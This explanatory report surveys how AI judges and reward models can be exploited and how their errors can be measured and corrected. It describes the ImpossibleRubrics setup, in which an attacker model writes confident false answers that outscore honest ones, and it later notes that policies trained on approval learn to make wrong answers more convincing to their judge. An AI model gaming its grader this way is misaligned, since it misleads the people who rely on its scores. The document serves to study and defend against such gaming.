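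*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 such cases, each a question with a few documents that can't support the answer the question demands. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that an AI judge uses to score answers. Developers increasingly let language models write the rubrics and then use the scores as rewards. Each question in the benchmark also has a "certificate", hidden from the model that writes the rubric, which lists what an honest answer must and must not claim.

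One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, though the documents mention no prevention trials. A model wrote a rubric that gave "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents give no such figure scored 36.

For each question, a language model writes a rubric. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as highly as possible. A judge scores this answer and an honest reference answer, and a verifier compares the attacker's answer with the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as well as the honest one.

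Across 150 of the questions, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 hard questions, the range was 36% to 98%. These rates are inflated because the researchers chose questions on which at least two of three earlier models failed.

Qin and colleagues also tried two fixed kinds of rubric on the hard questions. A naive rubric, which rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging, could be exploited on 64% of them (95% confidence interval, 49% to 78%). Rubrics based on the certificates had no failures in 45 cases, partly because the verifier used the same certificates. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did no better than the naive one, perhaps because the attacker could learn from specific criteria exactly which false claims to make.

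A rubric could avoid exploitation by rewarding every refusal to answer. To rule this out, the researchers included 48 answerable questions as a negative control. On these, a good rubric should rank the correct answer above both an unnecessary refusal and a confident mistake. Rubrics from three Claude models did so in all 144 cases. But the naive rubric also made no errors on 36 of these questions.

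The naive rubric could pass the test on answerable questions because a decisive answer to such a question can also be correct. The test was also easier because the wrong answers were fixed in advance, and no attacker had tailored them to the rubric. When the researchers asked an attacker to write persuasive refusals, it declined in 11 of 36 cases and gave the correct answer instead. The naive rubric's 64% and 0% therefore come from tests of unequal difficulty, and passing the answerable questions rules out only very bad rubrics.

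Rubrics can still be useful when nobody is trying to exploit them. Qin and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of 18 hard questions without seeing the rubric. The rubric selected an honest answer for all 13 questions that had one, but the other five had none. Overall, 28% of the selected answers violated the certificate, compared with 44% for answers chosen at random.

The exploitation rates also depend on the verifier, which is itself an automated judge. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, changing the verifier raised the rate from 33% to 67% or 76%. The researchers couldn't say which verifier was right.

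### How controls mislead

A clean result may only mean that the test wasn't sensitive enough. *CleanScore* (2026) audits whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, and tests the audit by training small models on some of those questions. In one family of models, training on exact copies raised the audit's measure by 2.0 percentage points, but training on paraphrases did not detectably change it (−0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.5). A team can test its own controls similarly by training a reward model on labels with a known bias and checking whether the controls detect that bias.

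Two biases can also cancel out. If a reward model scores long answers higher and lists lower, adding a long list may leave its score unchanged. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result, and which bias the control should detect and in which direction.

A control can fail because the control itself was faulty, even when the main result is sound. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) trained a preference model and found that it favoured text from the later stages of a language model's training, almost entirely because that text had more citations. As a placebo, the study compared two of the later stages with each other, but this comparison wasn't neutral either, so a preference there wouldn't have shown a problem with the main result.

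Even a well-made negative control can detect only the bias it shares with the main test. In Fein and colleagues' study, several newer reward models no longer favoured long answers but still often favoured answers that agreed with a mistaken user.

Training against a control can also ruin it as a test. A reward model trained on unanswerable questions might learn to recognise their typical phrasing and still reward bluffs when a question is unanswerable for a less familiar reason. Developers can guard against this by keeping some kinds of control out of training and writing new controls after each round.

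## Correcting judgments with a sample of measured outcomes

Negative controls can show that a reward model favours confident answers, but they seldom show how many of the answers it approves are wrong. To learn that, a team needs an *audit sample*, which is a set of cases, ideally chosen at random, whose outcomes it measures independently of the usual judgments. For code, the team might pick 200 changes at random, including ones the reviewers rejected, and run each in an isolated copy of the system to see whether it fails.

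Even a small audit, which compares judgments with measured outcomes, helps to narrow down the share of correct answers, because it shows how often the judge approves wrong answers and rejects correct ones. More judgments can't replace the audit, because an approval rate of 80%, however precisely measured, is consistent with many different shares of correct answers.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

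Suppose an audit finds that the judge accepts 95% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 60% of wrong ones (its specificity). The judge's approvals then consist of 95% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Solving for the true share of correct answers gives

true share = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 72.7%

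Out of 1,000 answers, 727 are correct. The judge approves 691 of those and 109 of the 273 wrong ones, which makes 800.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that the uncorrected score can be too high or too low. With the error rates above, it is too high for any model that is right less than 89% of the time and too low for a better one. It also understates differences between models, since a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the score by only 5.5 points.

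The corrected figure depends heavily on the error rates. If the specificity were 50%, the true share would be 66.7%, and at 70% it would be 76.9%. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. They tested this method on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's errors and the rest to check the result. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time for each of six models, but they were wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points. Because the test treated users' votes as the truth, it shows that the method can recover human judgments from an AI judge's verdicts, not that it can recover facts.

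### Adding the average error

Another correction, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need separate error rates. Write 1 for a correct or approved answer and 0 otherwise. Then

estimate = average judgment over all cases + average of (outcome − judgment) in the audit

Suppose a random audit of 200 answers finds 25 wrong ones that the judge approved and 7 correct ones that it rejected. The average difference is (7 − 25) / 200, or −0.09, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71. The error rates in the first example give an expected difference of −0.073, and a sample of 200 can easily be off by two points.

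The table compares the precision of three estimates for that judge, assuming a random audit of 200 answers and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Measured outcomes alone, ignoring the judge | ±6.2 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |

The team would do better to report the audit alone than to correct the judge's verdicts with the error-rate method. Prediction-powered inference improves on the audit alone, but only as much as measuring 83 more outcomes would.

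Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats human evaluation with the same number of human labels. Even under the most favourable conditions, a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to do better. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini qualified.

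The error-rate correction has an advantage over adding the average error when a team applies an old audit to new work. Suppose a new batch of answers is only 50% correct, and the judge still accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. It approves 67.5% of the batch. The error-rate formula corrects this to the true 50%. Adding the old average error of −0.073 gives 60%, because that average came from a batch with fewer wrong answers to approve by mistake.

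Teams may also want to audit some cases more often than others. In the example, a team might check 10% of the 800 approved answers and 50% of the 200 rejected ones. It would expect to find about 11 wrong answers among the approved and 18 correct ones among the rejected. Averaging these 180 cases as they stand would suggest that the judge is too strict. The remedy is to divide each audited difference by the chance that the team would audit that case:

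estimate = average over all cases of [judgment + (audited / chance of audit) × (outcome − judgment)]

where "audited" is 1 for audited cases and 0 for the rest. The 11 mistaken approvals now count as 110 and the 18 mistaken rejections as 36, so the estimate is (800 − 110 + 36) / 1,000, or 72.6%. Statisticians call this kind of estimate *doubly robust*. It is right on average if the audit chances are right, however poor the judge, and it is also right if the judgments are accurate predictions of the outcomes but the audit chances are wrong. A team that runs its own lottery knows the chances exactly.

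### Using the corrections in training

The same subtraction can correct a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss on each pair is

−log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

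where π is the probability that the policy writes an answer, π₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to that model. Their debiased version, DDPO, combines a large set of AI-labelled pairs with a small set that has both AI and human labels:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the small set

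The second term is zero when the AI and the human agree. When they disagree, it replaces the AI's label with the human's. The weight w matters if the two sets of answers came from different models. It is larger for pairs that the model behind the AI-labelled set would have been more likely to write than the other model.

The method assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the human-labelled set covers the kinds of answers in the larger set, and that the human labels are right. Xia and colleagues prove that the method needs fewer human labels when the AI judge usually agrees with people. If the judge and people disagree on 10% of pairs, the human sample's part of the error bound is as small as if the sample were ten times larger.

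In three of the tests, 40% of the labels were flipped at random, and the correct label was then restored for a random 20% of the pairs. In a fourth, a small language model supplied the biased labels and a larger one stood in for the human. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a fixed baseline. For film reviews, the baseline was the starting model's output, and for the other tasks it was a set of reference answers.

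| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO recovered 77% to 92% of the loss from random flips but only 60% of the loss from the small model's labels. The second result, in the last row, is the most relevant because random flips don't teach a model to copy its judge. If 40% of labels flip at random, a clearly better answer still wins 60% of the time, so the flips weaken the preference in the data without reversing it.

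A second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's. It is doubly robust and, in theory, makes the best possible use of the labels. It won 71.7% of summary comparisons, compared with 66.2% for its uncorrected counterpart and 85.3% with perfect labels. A simpler method with no correction for bias won 73.1%. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's win rate to 77.6%.

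In all of these experiments, AI models or an automated sentiment classifier judged which output won. Language models also often stood in for the humans. The same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model represented the trustworthy human in one test of DDPO and the biased AI judge in a test of DIPO. The results therefore show that a small set of labels can move a policy towards whichever source the researchers chose to trust.

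### When errors depend on the case

The error-rate formula also has a version for training. Let μ be the chance that a good answer gets a bad label and ν the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. If L₁ is the loss for treating the answer as good and L₀ the loss for treating it as bad, the corrected losses are

for a good label: [(1 − ν) × L₁ − μ × L₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

for a bad label: [(1 − μ) × L₀ − ν × L₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

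For the judge in the first example, μ is 0.05 and ν is 0.40, so an approval counts as 1.09 × L₁ − 0.09 × L₀ and a rejection as 1.73 × L₀ − 0.73 × L₁. Rejections get more weight because this judge rarely rejects a correct answer. Averaged over the judge's mistakes, these losses equal those from perfect labels.

A judge's error rates usually vary from case to case. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate μ and ν separately for each answer, using clean labels for 5% of the training data. They train a small network to predict them, use its predictions to correct the noisy labels, and adjust the network until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar texts.

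They tested this on three public datasets after corrupting the labels with simulated errors that varied between answers. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

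On HelpSteer, a version with one error rate for all answers reached only 0.10, so much of the benefit came from letting the rates vary. Policies trained on the corrected reward models also scored higher on three safety benchmarks. One Qwen model's HarmBench score rose from 0.67 without correction to 0.79 with it. However, the clean labels were the datasets' original ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, which are still judgments.

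The formula fails when μ and ν add up to 1, because its denominator is then zero. This happens with the reviewer who rejected every very long code change, since μ is 1 and ν is 0 for those changes. The rejections don't depend on quality, so no reweighting can recover information about quality from them. DDPO's subtraction doesn't divide by this quantity and could still use audited outcomes for long changes, but it needs enough of them. If 3% of changes are very long, a random audit of 200 will contain about six, so a team that suspects a problem with long changes should audit them at a higher rate.

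### Feedback from people who choose to give it

Many companies have far more clicks, copies and upvotes than paid ratings, but users respond mostly to answers they feel strongly about. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a reward model for such data that makes two corrections. The first models how mistaken feedback arises and changes the loss to allow for it. The second weights each example using a propensity score, which here is the probability that a user gives feedback on that response.

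Standard propensity weighting divides each example by this probability. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 factual answers, of which users like 80%, and 500 conversational replies, of which they like 40%. Users rate 10% of the factual answers and 2% of the conversational replies, giving 40 likes in 50 ratings and 4 likes in 10. The unweighted like rate is 44 out of 60, or 73%. Dividing the likes in each group by that group's propensity gives 40/0.10 + 4/0.02 = 600 likes out of 1,000, or 60%, which is the true rate.

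This works if, among similar replies, whether a user responds is unrelated to their opinion. If people who like a factual answer are twice as likely to respond as people who dislike it, the weighted figure will still be too high. The same assumption fails for selective labels when a reviewer notices something the log doesn't record.

After policy training, CausalRM produced reported gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, both safety benchmarks. Propensity weights have also worked outside language models. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) used them to train a search engine for scientific articles on 21 days of clicks. In live tests, the weighted ranking beat both the existing ranking and one trained on unweighted clicks. The tests also measured clicks, so they show better predictions of what people choose, which is close to what a search engine's owners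 want.

Some feedback has no negative form. A user may copy a good answer, but nobody presses a button to not copy a bad one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two things, liking the answer and being inclined to copy it. If r is the chance that a user likes an answer and t the chance that they would copy one they liked, then

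chance that a user liked an uncopied answer = r × (1 − t) / (1 − r × t)

If 60% of answers succeed and users copy only successful ones, many uncopied answers will still have succeeded. The share is 43% for factual answers if users copy half of the successful ones, and 59% for casual conversation if they copy 5%. Counting every uncopied answer as a failure would be a serious mistake in both cases. Meta's model of Love reactions counted replies that got no heart this way.

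The method trains one model to estimate r and another to estimate t. It is unbiased if both models are right, but the copy rate gives only the product r × t. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like the answer and half of those copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. Separating r from t requires other information, such as the form of the models or, more reliably, asking a sample of users whether they like the answer. The researchers tested the method on simulated copies, where they knew what users liked.

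### Removing known influences from real outcomes

Even when a company records outcomes, they may not reflect the text's effect. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of holiday rentals. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because the rentals are cheap, and a model trained on bookings could then advertise a luxury villa as affordable.

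Loghmani showed the effect with answers from Academia Stack Exchange, where Monday posts get higher scores than Friday posts, probably because more people are reading. He added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the edited answers. A model trained to imitate the answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its own, close to the expected one in seven. A model trained with DPO to prefer high-scoring answers did so in 21.2%.

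A model can still learn something about outcomes from confounded data. Upworthy, a news site, ran randomised tests of its headlines, so the true winners are known. A model trained on those tests picked the better headline with an AUC of 0.82. Loghmani then kept only one headline from each test, as if the site had never run a comparison, and a model trained on those headlines had an AUC of 0.74. Part of the drop may be because the second model had only about a quarter as many headlines.

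His correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that influences add up:

outcome = effect of the text and its context + effect of known confounders + noise

Loghmani used an instrumental variable to estimate the second term, then subtracted it before training. He tested this method on sports headlines with an artificial score that rewarded positive sentiment and team popularity. In the harder version, sad news was also more popular, which almost exactly cancelled the reward for positive headlines.

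| Reward used in training | Average sentiment, popularity unrelated | Average sentiment, sad news more popular |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Observed score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Before this training, the average was 0.48. In the harder version, only subtracting the confounder helped much. But Loghmani had built the score as a sum, so the method's main assumption was true by design. He used a simulation because he couldn't tell which influences in the real data were confounders. For example, clicks on Upworthy vary by month, perhaps because the audience changed or because the site hired better editors. Subtracting the monthly average would remove a confounder in the first case and real quality in the second. The method also can't subtract influences nobody recorded,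 such as a code reviewer's unwritten worry.

### Deciding whether to correct at all

A correction for style can do harm if elaborate answers really are better. Xu and colleagues suggest using a few trusted comparisons, or *anchors*, to decide whether to apply the correction. The developer scores the answers with and without it, and applies it only if the corrected scores agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones.

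This rule was tested on 60 pools of answers with five judges, using 100 random sets of anchors per pool, for a total of 6,000 decisions at each number of anchors. The rule switched on a harmful correction twice with five anchors and never with ten or more. But the 6,000 decisions are not independent, because each pool supplied 100 of them, and finding no failures in 60 pools is compatible with failures in up to 6% of pools.

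The rule is safe partly because it often leaves the correction off, even when the correction would help. In pools where it would have helped, the rule switched it on only 34% of the time with ten anchors and 59% with 40. With 40 anchors, the judges found 76% of the best answers in those pools, compared with 85% if the correction had always been on. The 40 anchors cost about $0.14 when a stronger AI judge supplied them, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation, though a developer can reuse them. Anchors from a stronger judge can also share the cheap judge's mistakes, in which case the rule may approve a correction that makes the judgments less accurate.

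### Why audits expire

Careful human labels are still judgments, and experts can miss the same errors the judge misses. For code, failed runs and later defects are better measures of the outcome. For a legal opinion or a long-term plan, an expert's view may be the only measure available, and the corrected figure is then an estimate of what experts would say.

Real outcomes can also arrive late. If half of all defects appear within a month of release, a team that closes its audit after a month will measure a defect rate of 6% when the true rate is 12%. Waiting longer gives a more accurate figure, but the team may have replaced the model by then. Hindsight feedback from a simulator is quicker but depends on the simulator being right.

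Training is harder to correct for because it can make wrong answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the judge in the first example goes from accepting 40% of wrong answers to accepting 65%, while the true share of correct answers stays at 72.7%. The approval rate rises from 80% to 86.8%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a corrected share of 85%, which looks like a 12-point improvement even though the true share hasn't changed. Correcting with the old average error instead gives 79.5%, which is also too high.

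Reweighting the old audit won't correct the judgments if the policy has since learned a new way to get high ratings from its judge. Xia and colleagues assume that every answer the policy might write had a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-labelled set, which is no longer true of such a policy. The team has to measure outcomes on a new random sample of the current policy's outputs, and repeat this after each substantial round of training.

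### Bounds when nobody can measure the outcome

Sometimes no audit is available. Frauen and colleagues recommend *sensitivity analysis* and partial identification as research directions for preference data whose usual assumptions fail. Sensitivity analysis examines how a conclusion changes as an unknown error varies over a plausible range. The two calculations below apply this idea to a judge by analogy.

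Suppose a team knows only that its judge approves 80% of answers. It is willing to assume that the judge accepts between 90% and 100% of correct answers and rejects between 50% and 90% of wrong ones. Putting the extremes into the error-rate formula gives

lowest: (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (1.00 + 0.50 − 1) = 60%

highest: (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 87.5%

This range is only as trustworthy as the assumed limits, which should come from a source other than the judge, such as audits of similar tasks where outcomes are available.

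It is often more useful to work out how large an error would overturn a decision. Suppose a new policy gets 84% approval where the old one got 80%, and the team wants to know whether its answers are more often correct. If the judge started with the earlier error rates and the true share of correct answers stayed at 72.7%, the judge would have to accept 55% of wrong answers instead of 40% to produce the new approval rate. In Wen and colleagues' three experiments, training raised the acceptance of wrong outputs by 18 to 24 points. A rise of 15 points is quite plausible after training on approval, so the team shouldn't take the extra four points of approval as evidence that the new policy is better.
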